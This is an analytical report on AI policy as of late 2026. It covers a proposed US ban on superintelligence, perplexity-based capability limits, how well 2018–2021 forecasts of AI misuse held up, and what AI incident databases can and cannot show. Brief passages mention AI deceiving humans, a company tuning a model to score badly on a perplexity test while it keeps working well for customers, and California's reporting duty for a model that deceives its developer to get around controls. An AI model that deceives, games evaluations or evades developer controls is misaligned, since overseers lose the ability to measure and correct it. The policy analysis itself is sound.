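Under the first definition, an inspector would have to choose the tasks, the people to compare the system with, and the share of tasks on which it must match them. Current systems are very uneven, and one may prove theorems that most mathematicians can't, then fail at an office task that a new employee would manage. It might already be illegal if the inspector compared it with an average adult on written tasks, but well within the law if compared with the best expert in every field.

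The word "match" in the bill's first definition matters because most people use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability, and "artificial general intelligence" for AI that equals it. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the bill's first definition could have covered a product already on sale.

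The second definition is even harder to test, because no inspector can safely let a system try to overthrow a government. The bill partly addresses this by also banning "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples are the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Testers can examine these more directly, but some are common. Poker programs, for example, have deceived human players by bluffing for years without endangering the public.

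*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This criticism is fair, because the sponsors cite the behaviour of existing systems as a reason to act and then propose to ban much the same abilities. They could answer that they mean the bill to cover existing systems, since the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But then they would have to defend a bill that immediately affects products many people use.

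A regulator could avoid judging a model's abilities by measuring the computation used to train it, as California's SB 1047 partly did with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Computation is easy to count, and a developer knows the approximate total before training starts. But it is becoming a poor guide to ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less computation than that threshold, including some of the most capable models anywhere.

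On 30 November 2026 Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company could pass one after showing that its safeguards were adequate, so these are conditional limits rather than a ban. They suggested measuring ability by *perplexity*, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had also signed the call for red lines.

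Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and, at each step, gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The tester records the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next. For a passage of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) / *N*].

Suppose a passage has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The perplexity is 4, which means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would score 1.

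The measure is attractive for an inspector because it produces one number, needs no panel of experts to grade answers, and works on any text. It also tends to improve smoothly as developers train larger models on more data, so a company could estimate roughly when it would reach a limit. Kaplan led the study that made this pattern famous, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

Kaplan nevertheless objected to the proposal on 4 December, but he also published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. One objection is that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Developers usually train a model to predict text first and then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and they reward it for succeeding. This second stage can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out a long plan without making it better at predicting a newspaper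 article. Giving the model more time to reason, or tools such as a web browser, can have the same effect.

Kaplan also argued that perplexity is easy to game. A company that wanted to stay under a limit could train its model on less of the kind of text inspectors use, or adjust the finished model to predict ordinary text badly but still work well for customers. Inspectors could keep their test passages secret and insist on examining the model before its final training, but they would be measuring a different system from the one the company sells.

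The last objection is that if the limit worked, companies would look for improvements it does not cover. Kaplan therefore expects them to rely more on reinforcement learning. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and would be bound by any shared limit, which is a reason to read its criticism with some care. But the argument does not depend on who makes it, since companies respond in similar ways to most rules that limit one number.

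Human performance is also a poor reference point for a limit, because language models passed people at predicting text years ago. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people did worse than even fairly small models, which nobody would call superintelligent. A limit would therefore depend on a judgement about which perplexity corresponds to which dangerous ability, and that relationship changes whenever developers improve the training that follows the text-prediction stage. A very low perplexity could still be a good reason to examine a model more closely, but a higher one would not show that the model was safe.

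## How well did earlier studies foresee the harms of AI?

Anyone who proposes a ban on an AI use before it causes harm is relying on a forecast. Some of researchers' published warnings about AI are now old enough to check. Four efforts from 2018 to 2021 are especially useful: a report on malicious uses, a ranking of future crimes, OpenAI's decision to hold back a language model, and a list of the risks of such models.

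A good forecast correctly identifies a harm, its victims, its scale and its timing. These four studies mostly identified the right harms but seldom gave dates. They overestimated the scale of harm from election deepfakes in 2024 and underestimated it for sexual deepfakes.

### A workshop in Oxford

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI against people. The report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. On the first day, participants heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then discussed threats and defences in groups. The next day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and practical. Brundage and Avin then led the writing and sent a draft to the participants and other experts.

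The 36 listed participants included researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft, as well as specialists in computer security, drones, autonomous weapons and law. None was listed as being from an organisation that helps victims of online abuse.

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to expand existing threats by making attacks cheaper, and to introduce new ones, such as convincing imitations of a person's voice. They also expected attacks to be more effective, better targeted and harder to trace. Their main example was *spear phishing*, in which an attacker researches a victim and writes a message that seems to come from somebody the victim knows. Spear phishing takes skilled work, so attackers had mostly saved it for valuable targets. If software did the research and writing, they could send these messages to huge numbers of people, even in languages they didn't speak.

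The report lists 19 kinds of misuse and illustrates some with short stories. In one, a cleaning robot carries a bomb to a finance minister. In another, criminals keep updating ransomware with break-in methods that AI has found, and tens of millions of people pay €300 each to recover their data. The report describes these as plausible uses of AI, not "definitive forecasts", and says that some might never happen.

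Some of the harms that *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* described in 2018 happened fairly soon. In March 2019 the head of a British energy company transferred €220,000 after a phone call from somebody who sounded like his boss, and the company's insurer blamed voice-cloning software. The paper also said that chatbots might eventually pose as another person on a video call. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video meeting with deepfakes of colleagues. Another of the paper's scenarios, an attack on a ministry using a cleaning robot, does not appear to have happened.

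### Ranking crimes in London

In February 2019, researchers at University College London (UCL) asked 31 people to rank crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. Fourteen were academics, ten came from the police, defence and other parts of government, and seven worked for companies. The researchers had gathered ideas for the crimes from research, the news and fiction.

Small groups judged each crime by the harm it would do, the criminal's profit, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to defeat. For each of these, they placed sticky notes on a grid with room for only a few crimes at either extreme. The organisers turned the positions into scores from −3 to +3, averaged and standardised them, and combined them:

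threat = min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit).

The first sum represents how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second how much damage it would do. The threat score is the smaller of the two, so a crime ranks high only if both sums are high. For example, a crime might score 1 for achievability, 1 for difficulty of defeat, −1 for harm and 0 for profit. The sums are 2 and −1, so its threat score is −1, and it ranks low even though it would be easy to carry out and hard to stop.

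Audio and video impersonation ranked first among the 18 crimes. The rest of the top group were driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. Impersonation and phishing were good choices. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but nobody appears to have used one in a terrorist attack. The 15 years run until 2034, so this could still happen.

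The ranking was less accurate at the bottom. Participants were least worried about forgery, which included selling AI-made art or music under false pretences, partly because AI was still poor at it. In September 2024 American prosecutors charged a musician, Michael Smith, with collecting more than $10 million in royalties by having bots play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. Although participants were looking 15 years ahead, they seem to have judged forgery by what AI could do in 2019.

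### The model OpenAI held back

The same month, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only the smallest of its four versions. In the announcement, *Better language models*, OpenAI listed misleading news articles and online impersonation among the possible misuses and said there could be others it could not yet anticipate. It released the larger versions in May, August and November.

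*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did during those nine months. Staff monitored forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They also consulted security experts and arranged for researchers at four academic institutions to study the model.

Researchers found that GPT-2 could do much of what OpenAI feared. Kreps and McCain at Cornell University picked the most readable fake news stories from the second-smallest version, and readers found them credible about 66 percent of the time. Stories picked from the two larger versions scored around 75 percent, about the same as real *New York Times* articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on writing from different extremist ideologies, and it produced text consistent with each one.

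Yet OpenAI found hardly any misuse. People on the forums talked about it, mainly because of the publicity around the announcement, but few had the skills to do it. The talk had declined by May. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that threats from less skilled attackers were "not as immediate as we previously thought". They could say much less about governments and sophisticated criminals, who don't plan their operations on public forums.

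Fortune (2025) reports that many academics had called the risk overblown from the start and that some suspected a publicity stunt. Two Brown University students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the largest version of GPT-2 in August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model did more to slow research on countermeasures than to stop people copying it, because such models were the best tools for recognising their own text. OpenAI's results only partly support this. Its best detector, which caught about 95 percent of the largest version's text, used a different kind of model, but OpenAI still needed samples of GPT-2's writing to train it.

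By November 2019, other developers had released larger models than GPT-2. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had kept to its staged release schedule anyway, to give the field a complete test case.

Solaiman and colleagues made more accurate predictions when they looked beyond GPT-2. They expected somebody to build an easy service for producing text in bulk, which unskilled people could misuse, but admitted they could not predict when. OpenAI, the developer of GPT-2, launched such a service, ChatGPT, three years later.

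OpenAI's later review of its forecasts, *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), reports that misuse often came "in different forms than we feared most", such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when it trained GPT-2, looked back at the decision in 2024, when training a model like GPT-2 cost about $20. He compared forecasters with financial traders, who can be right about what will happen but are unlikely to get the timing right (quoted in Willison, *GPT-2 five years later*, 2024).

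### A list of language model risks

In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Laura Weidinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, sorted 21 risks into six areas, including discrimination, misinformation, malicious use and harms that arise when people talk to chatbots. They drew on research in several fields and added risks from their own experience. They did not estimate how likely each risk was, but they hoped the list would help others foresee risks.

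*The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of many lists of AI risks, took a later version of their list as its starting point, partly because it was among the most cited. That version separates observed risks from anticipated ones. Stereotypes, hate speech and worse performance in some languages had already been observed, so listing them took no foresight.

The anticipated risks are a better test. They included scams, help writing code for cyberattacks, and people relying too much on a chatbot because it seems human. All three have since caused harm, and lawsuits over the deaths of young chatbot users have made this overreliance a political issue. Weidinger and colleagues probably have the best record of the four at naming harms. They also had the easiest task, since they wrote less than a year before ChatGPT and gave no dates, probabilities or estimates of scale.

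### Election deepfakes

Brundage and colleagues warned of realistic videos in which leaders seem to make inflammatory remarks, and of personalised disinformation targeting voters in swing districts. The London participants also worried about fake videos of public figures. In January 2023 a group that included two OpenAI researchers wrote that language models "will likely transform online influence operations", according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses Propaganda and Hacking Risks, Researchers Say* (2023).

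The elections of 2024, in which more than a billion people could vote, were the first big test of predictions about AI-made disinformation. Researchers found much less of it than many had feared. The Alan Turing Institute in London identified 27 viral pieces of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes across the British, French and European Parliament elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University studied 78 political deepfakes from elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers rated that year.

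One explanation is that forecasters concentrated on the cost of making propaganda, when finding an audience for it was harder. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the company had stopped five operations in three months, none of which seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using its services. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said the hardest part of a foreign campaign was still getting its material into the mainstream, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024). OpenAI's later threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes operators who still depend on ordinary websites and social media accounts.

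OpenAI can see only what people do with its own products, and Axios points out that it may not see all of that. Public counts also miss fakes that circulate in private messages or that nobody recognises. But AI misuse large enough to decide several elections would probably have left more traces. The prediction for 2024 correctly identified the type of harm but overstated its scale.

Brundage and colleagues also foresaw a less obvious harm, that realistic forgeries would make it easier for people to deny genuine evidence. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was an AI fake. A politician can do this without making a deepfake, so counts of deepfakes do not include such claims.

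By the US midterms of November 2026, AI was much more common in campaigns. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) gives a total more than 3,000 times that of 2024, which implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such ads that year. Not all the ads were deepfakes. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) describes some that used AI only in place of stock footage, but also one with an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 percent did not disclose it.

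The forecasters had mainly imagined foreign agents, extremists and criminals, but much of this material came from American political groups that bought advertising openly. The figures cover how much these groups spent and how often they disclosed their use of AI, but not whether the ads deceived anyone or changed a result. It is too soon after the election for good studies of these effects.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

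Brundage and colleagues cited a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62 percent of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. This is one of the few predictions in their report with a clear deadline, but it is hard to score because, as they noted, investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, simple automation or human labour. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI when they wrote in early 2018.

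Better evidence came years later. In an experiment published in 2024, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues sent people phishing emails that AI had researched and written. Fifty-four percent of recipients clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its model Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations, and that a few of the attacks succeeded.

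A much broader rise in AI-assisted attacks followed. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks with AI agents since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

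According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is at least eight times the earlier rate. Many of the breaches may have involved AI, but the figure includes them whether or not they did, and companies may also have become quicker to report.

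These reports match the 2018 prediction that AI would expand existing threats. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. Brundage and colleagues also foresaw how this would happen. They expected AI tools to spread quickly and doubted that developers could keep them from determined attackers. They were probably also right that small firms, poorer states and individuals would be left exposed, because governments and large companies would protect themselves first. The British agency thinks good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it saw, which suggests that weakly defended organisations suffered most, though nobody has published a full breakdown.

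Whether the forecast was right about the timing depends on which deadline one uses. The report covered only technologies that existed or were plausible within five years, or until February 2023. But its press release, the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, describes a forecast of rapid growth in cybercrime "during the next decade". The 2026 rise came after the first deadline but within the second. The London participants, whose forecast ran to 2034, ranked AI-driven cyberattacks only in the middle because they were less sure that criminals could carry them out.

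Lawmakers and companies can't blame poor foresight for their lack of preparation. Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2018 that most users were still vulnerable to simple attacks on software they had not updated. Updating software was already a familiar remedy, and it would have been worth doing even if AI had never improved. A ban on using AI for hacking would have added little, since the attacks were already crimes.

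### Sexual deepfakes, the harm they underrated

The first pornographic deepfakes appeared while Brundage and colleagues were finishing their report. They covered the videos in one paragraph, mainly as a sign that people would soon be unable to trust what they saw, and didn't discuss the harm to the women in them. The 18 crimes ranked in London did not include making sexual images of somebody without consent, although participants did consider fake evidence for blackmail. Eight months later, Deeptrace found that nearly all deepfake videos online were pornography.

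One cause was probably the choice of participants. Security experts tend to think about attacks on institutions, and a workshop with more people who support victims of harassment might well have produced a different list.

How the London participants thought about scale also played a part. They knew how damaging AI-assisted stalking and domestic abuse can be, but gave them a low score for harm because each crime targets a single person. They were looking for crimes in which one offender can reach thousands of victims. With a nudification tool, thousands of offenders can each harm one or two people they know, and the total harm can be just as large. Any ranking based on what a single attacker can do will miss harms of this kind.

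### Scoring the forecasts

The table gives a rough score for each effort as of December 2026.

| Forecast | Right harm? | Right victims? | Right scale? | Right time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford report, 2018 | Mostly; little on sexual deepfakes | Probably for cyberattacks; overlooked women in deepfakes | Too high for elections in 2024; right direction for cyberattacks | Late by a five-year deadline, in time by a ten-year one |
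| London crime ranking, 2019 | Yes for impersonation and phishing; not so far for driverless vehicles | Partly; favoured crimes against many people at once | Too low for forgery and crimes against individuals | Open until 2034 |
| GPT-2 release, 2019 | Yes for later models, hardly for GPT-2 | Too general to score | Too high | Several years too early |
| Language model risks, 2021 | Yes, across a wide range | Good on groups that face discrimination | None given | None given |

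Vague wording makes many of these scores debatable. Most of the warnings say that AI "may" or "could" cause a harm, which no event can prove wrong. The word "transform" is also vague. People can disagree about whether AI has transformed influence operations, because OpenAI stopped five of them in three months but their audiences were small. Predictions without a deadline are similarly hard to disprove, because the harm could always be still on its way.

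A predicted harm may also fail to occur because people acted on the warning. OpenAI says that its models' safeguards often kept influence operators from getting the content they wanted, so precautions may partly explain why 2024 was quieter than expected. This argument is weaker as a defence of OpenAI's decision to delay the release of GPT-2. The Brown students' copy was available from August 2019, and OpenAI found no significant misuse in the months that followed. If the delay had been preventing a large amount of fake news, at least some of it should have appeared once the copy was available. Sophisticated attackers may have used either model unnoticed, but the delay is unlikely to have stopped them.

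People also tend to remember the predictions that came true. Suppose each of the 19 misuses in the 2018 report had a 20 percent chance of occurring, independently of the others. The chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.8<sup>19</sup>, or nearly 99 percent, and on average about four would occur. A reader who had forgotten the other 15 would see those four as impressive foresight. This mistake is easier to avoid when forecasters attach a probability to each prediction.

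Published retrospectives could correct for some of this, but the best-known ones concern GPT-2 and come from people involved in the decision, who don't all agree. In March 2025 Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting the history of the release. OpenAI had described its 2019 caution as suited to a world in which AI advances in sudden jumps, while Brundage said the gradual release was an early example of the company's current approach.

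No well-known retrospective seems to have scored each prediction in the Oxford report, the London ranking or the DeepMind list. The Oxford report would have been the easiest to start with. Its five-year horizon ended in February 2023, while members of the European Parliament were still deciding which practices to add to Article 5.

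## What can records of past incidents say about harms still to come?

A lawmaker who distrusts predictions can look at records of past harm. The two best-known public records for AI are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. Much of the gap arises because the database depends on volunteers and human editors, while the monitor uses software that scans the news.

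### How the two collections work

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a news article, court filing or other source. If an editor decides that it describes an event already in the database, the source is added to that incident as another *report* instead of creating a new incident. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to exclude an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors also mark *variants*, which are separate incidents in which the same system causes similar harm for similar reasons, so readers can see that a failure keeps recurring.

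Just 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested whether software could help editors match new reports to old incidents. They trained models on part of a collection of 3,805 reports about 815 incidents, and the models ranked incidents by how similar in meaning they were to a new report. Using the full text instead of the headline alone improved the rankings by 15 to 25 percentage points. But every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the collection, so the test did not measure whether software could identify a new incident.

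The OECD's monitor starts from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. They then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. If two of the three articles about an event describe only a possible harm, the event counts as a hazard. Finally, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model checks whether the new event belongs with any of them.

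The monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD acknowledges that the monitor is likely to record later articles as separate events. A death, the lawsuit ten months later and the settlement could therefore appear as three incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm, or failing to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three cases remained. The 3,791 incidents that the European Commission sorted for its review of Article 5 came from the same monitor, so they probably included many duplicates too.

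Entries in the AI Incident Database can have the opposite problem, because one entry may cover thousands of cases. The same search of that database returned 12 entries for 2025, which together covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. One entry was based on a statement from OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

### What the news leaves out

According to Mengesha and colleagues, a harm has to pass six filters before it enters either collection. Somebody must notice it, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record, and pass it to someone who reports it. The report must then be picked up by the database and judged to fit the definition. Even if half of the harms that reached each filter passed it, fewer than 2 percent would pass all six.

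Some harms get into incident records much more easily than others. If a chatbot gives an American user a shocking answer, the story may spread within hours. If a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, each victim loses a little and perhaps no journalist ever writes about it. Atherton and McGregor warn that wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events are likely to be overrepresented in the records.

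The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes, some with a growing share of coverage, some with a shrinking share and some that come and go. A theme's share can shrink even as the problem grows. Suppose stories about privacy rise from 100 to 150 a month while all stories about AI harm rise from 1,000 to 3,000. Privacy's share falls from 10 to 5 percent, even though the number of privacy stories rises by half.

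### Why counts mislead

The number of incidents on record depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded.

Suppose recorded incidents double in a year, from 100 to 200, while use grows fourfold, from 1 million uses to 4 million. Recorded incidents have fallen from 100 per million uses to 50. If the share of incidents recorded stayed the same, each use is on average half as likely to cause an incident. If that share doubled because journalists became more interested in AI, the actual rate has fallen to a quarter of its old level.

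The total still matters because twice as many people have been hurt. A government needs the total to plan help for victims and the rate to judge whether safeguards work.

Mengesha and colleagues applied this reasoning to conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that about 4 million such conversations took place in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The share of conversations with these failures therefore fell from 60 to 33 percent, although the number rose by two thirds.

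These figures are rough. They rest largely on OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, and on its own tests of how often its models respond badly. Mengesha and colleagues applied both to all chatbots, including companion chatbots, which may behave quite differently. OpenAI ran those tests on especially difficult conversations, so the true number of bad responses may be much lower. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors in their estimates, they put the probability that use had grown while the rate fell at about 59 percent, and the probability that the rate had risen at about 10 percent. The remaining 32 percent or so gave no clear result.

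Even a rough estimate may be impossible for deliberate harms, because criminals don't disclose how often they try to deceive people and failed attempts usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

### Borrowing from public health

Epidemiologists face similar problems, because doctors report cases late and publicity about a disease leads more people to get tested. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating AI incidents as health agencies treat outbreaks. Experts would declare which of six phases a harm is in, instead of trying to measure it exactly.

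| Phase | What the evidence would show |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No recorded incidents, perhaps because nobody has detected them |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents at a low rate |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents growing faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A persistently high rate |
| Endemic, mitigated | Continuing incidents, but less often and less severe |
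| Rare, mitigated | Few, mild incidents, with controls that work |

A harm's move from rare occurrence to rapid expansion would be an early signal. Officials could watch a harm while it was rare, but they would investigate at once if incidents began to grow faster than use of the AI. Abraham and colleagues also suggest checking whether a harm stays in a worrying phase over several assessments, since a single bad month may mean little. They leave the exact thresholds for action to future work.

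The statistical method first estimates how many recent incidents nobody has reported yet. It then divides the number of incidents by a measure of use and, for deepfakes, also adjusts for public attention using Google searches. Finally, it looks for lasting changes in the adjusted series and assigns each month a phase based on how far the level is from average and whether it has been rising over three months.

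Abraham and colleagues tested this on self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. They could therefore compare the AI Incident Database with a much more complete record. When they assigned phases from each record separately, the two agreed in 15.3 percent of months, and chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7 percent. A standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance:

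κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.06.

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The news-based record also missed three of the five lasting changes that the method found in the mandatory reports.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should interpret the data and that software should not declare phases by itself. To illustrate, they read the database's reports and identified events that changed the risk in California, such as the robotaxi company Cruise leaving the market after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. This is a weak test of expert judgement because they had already seen the mandatory data and knew how events had turned out, which may have helped them. It would have been fairer to test a panel that had seen only the news reports.

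They also studied 296 deepfake incidents, for which no mandatory record exists. As a stand-in for use, they counted the stars (a kind of bookmark) that programmers had given eight deepfake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. With the method, they found a lasting rise from March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged.

The analysis that found this apparent early warning used data up to September 2025. A turning point is much easier to find with three more years of data than it would have been at the time. Abraham and colleagues link the rise to two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but these only appeared in 2023.

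The method also classed the five years before March 2022 as dormant, although DeepNude and the Telegram bot both appeared in that period. A government that relied on this signal would have missed the early warnings about nudification tools.

Phase declarations can still be useful, because journalists and officials will draw conclusions from incident records anyway. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model" in a blog post. Four days later, *The Guardian* attributed a similar claim to a "study".

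### What aviation and medicine have

Aviation regulators know how many flights take off and how many hours aircraft fly, so they can calculate accident rates. In the United States, crews can also report mistakes and near misses in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, so crews don't have to report to the regulator that could punish them. Turri and Dzombak (2022) suggest that anonymous submissions could likewise encourage people to report AI incidents where no law requires it.

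Near misses reveal weaknesses before anyone is hurt. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for monitoring AI near misses. The AI Incident Database contains only those that have become public.

Drug companies must pass on reports of serious side effects to regulators, and sales and prescriptions show roughly how many people take a drug. But doctors and patients report only a small share of side effects, so regulators also compare drugs with one another. They divide the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction by the same share for all other drugs, which gives the *proportional reporting ratio*. If 10 percent of the reports about one drug mention liver damage, compared with 2 percent for other drugs, the ratio is 5. Regulators often investigate when the ratio is at least 2 and there are three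 or more cases.

Researchers could compare chatbots in the same way without knowing how many people use each one. If a high share of the reports about one chatbot involved self-harm, that would be a reason to examine it, though a single famous lawsuit could also raise that share.

### Carrying old lessons to new designs

Developers can use incident records to look for failures that a new product might repeat. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool for this, built from 2,034 past incidents and 10,443 AI products. A language model describes every product and incident by eight features, such as the technology, the field and the intended users. The tool then ranks incidents by how many features they share with a given product and how similar the descriptions are.

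For an email marketing service, the tool suggested an incident in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while a simpler program that compared only the text suggested one in which Amazon's voice assistant proposed a dangerous physical challenge. The language model GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose the tool's suggestion over the simpler program's in 86.2 percent of 246 such comparisons, and in 85.3 percent of 150 comparisons for products added to the collection after the tool's training data ended.

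These results are less impressive than they sound. GPT-4o judged the tool's output but had also supplied the relevance scores from which the tool learned, so the judgments partly measured GPT-4o's agreement with itself. It is somewhat reassuring that one of the researchers made the same choice as GPT-4o in 86 percent of a sample of 50 comparisons. But Tang and colleagues tested only whether the old cases seemed relevant, which is easier than predicting new ones, and did not check whether any product went on to cause the harm that the tool suggested.

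Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people with AI experience to plan a risk assessment before and after using the tool. Participants rated their second plan higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and clarity. There was no comparison group, so their plans may have improved simply because they had spent longer thinking about the risks. One participant said that a first judgement had been "just like a gut feeling", whereas the incident reports provided reasons for it. Participants also pointed out things the tool ignored, such as vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, and the researchers added 13 features as a result.

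### What companies must now report

Governments have begun to require incident reports instead of relying on the news. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, cover developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 |
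| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours |

California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries from the theft of a model or the loss of control over one. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore report this last kind of incident before anyone is harmed. Sidhu and colleagues point out that an earlier version of New York's law set a much higher threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The AI Act's definition leaves out near misses.

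These duties would have missed most of the harms that led to recent bans, because the AI Act's high-risk list covers neither nudification tools nor most companion chatbots. Providers may also file few reports under Article 73 before the postponed high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. The Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody is required to combine or publish the two sets of reports. California and New York do not require companies to publish their reports either.

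Companies can also report only the incidents they notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. None of the three laws requires companies to publish usage figures alongside incidents. California's car data was so useful because it included both.

### Harms without a precedent

Incident records are most useful for showing that a known harm is growing or that a failure keeps recurring. They are much less useful for identifying new kinds of harm. Mengesha and colleagues say their method "will not identify emergent harm mechanisms". Under the phase model, a harm that nobody has seen stays in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase.

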